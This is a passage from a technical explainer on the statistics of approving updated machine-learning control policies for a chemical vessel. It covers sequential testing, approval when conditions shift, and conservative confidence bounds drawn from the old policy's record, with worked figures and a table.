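The factors compare a good policy, which fails in 1 shift in 20,000, with one whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. If the true failure rate is at or above the limit, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Engineers can approve the policy as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes about 60,000 clean shifts, plus another 14,000 for each failure. A fixed test needs only 30,000 clean shifts, but a single failure ends it.

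All these methods can fail when conditions change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier ways of controlling errors over a series of approvals require data from a constant distribution, and seeks rules that tolerate shifts. Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which the ranking of the versions changed over time. Their strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, while the original version would have scored 0.77, because inferior versions looked better when they were tested. On the vessel, a policy could win a comparison on live data collected only in winter, when the cooling water is cold, and then do worse in July. Simulated comparisons should cover all seasons in fixed proportions.

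### When the old version's record counts for the new one

Under the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Each new version would therefore start with no evidence, and most updates would be impossible to justify from plant experience. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. A small change can greatly reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how relevant.

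Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start from a single belief: the assessor is confident to degree c that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the old system's failure probability is known to be p, the expected failure probability of the new one is at most

1 − c(1 − p)

Suppose the old policy causes exactly 0.1 demands a year and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The bound is then about 10% per shift, or 110 demands a year, because the remaining 10% of the belief could rest on a policy that fails in every shift. Trouble-free running quickly rules out anything that bad. Their method gives these upper bounds on the expected number of demands a year:

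| Confidence that the new policy is no worse | Before it runs | After a clean month | After a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 11 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% has the same effect as almost a year of running. These are expected rates, not 95% limits, and in practice uncertainty about the old policy's rate would weaken the bounds.

The bound never falls below the old policy's 0.1 a year, however long the new policy runs, because a policy that is "no worse" may be exactly as bad. Littlewood and colleagues can get below such a floor if the assessor also believes that the old system may have no faults. In one of their examples, 50% confidence that the old system has no faults lowers the bound after 10,000 clean tests from 0.001 to 0.000037. Such a belief can be reasonable for a simple protection program, but it seems hard to justify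 for a network with 70,000 weights.

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's whole range of likely failure rates as the starting belief for the new one. This is too optimistic, although it seems cautious. In one example with 100,000 failure-free tests, it gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the cautious bound is 26 in a million. The assessor doesn't know how much better the new system might be, and this method makes a favourable assumption about it.

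The result therefore depends heavily on where the confidence comes from. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. Any failure of the new system should also have been a failure of the old one, so the confidence can be very high. One such monitor would be a device that stops the feed when the vessel is too cold. A bug fix deserves less confidence, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, and the record of similar fixes can show how often.

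Retraining deserves even less confidence, because it can change the controller's response to every combination of measurements. If 18 of a supplier's last 20 retrained policies were no worse than their predecessors, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be no worse is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 86%. Comparing the old and new policies directly in simulation can raise this figure, but only as far as the owner trusts the simulator.

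The same mathematics applies when the controller stays the same but its surroundings change. Littlewood and colleagues mention the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new launcher would be no more demanding. Similarly, if a frozen policy has run for years without failure and the vessel then gets a new catalyst, the owner has to show that the new reaction is no harder to control before counting those years.
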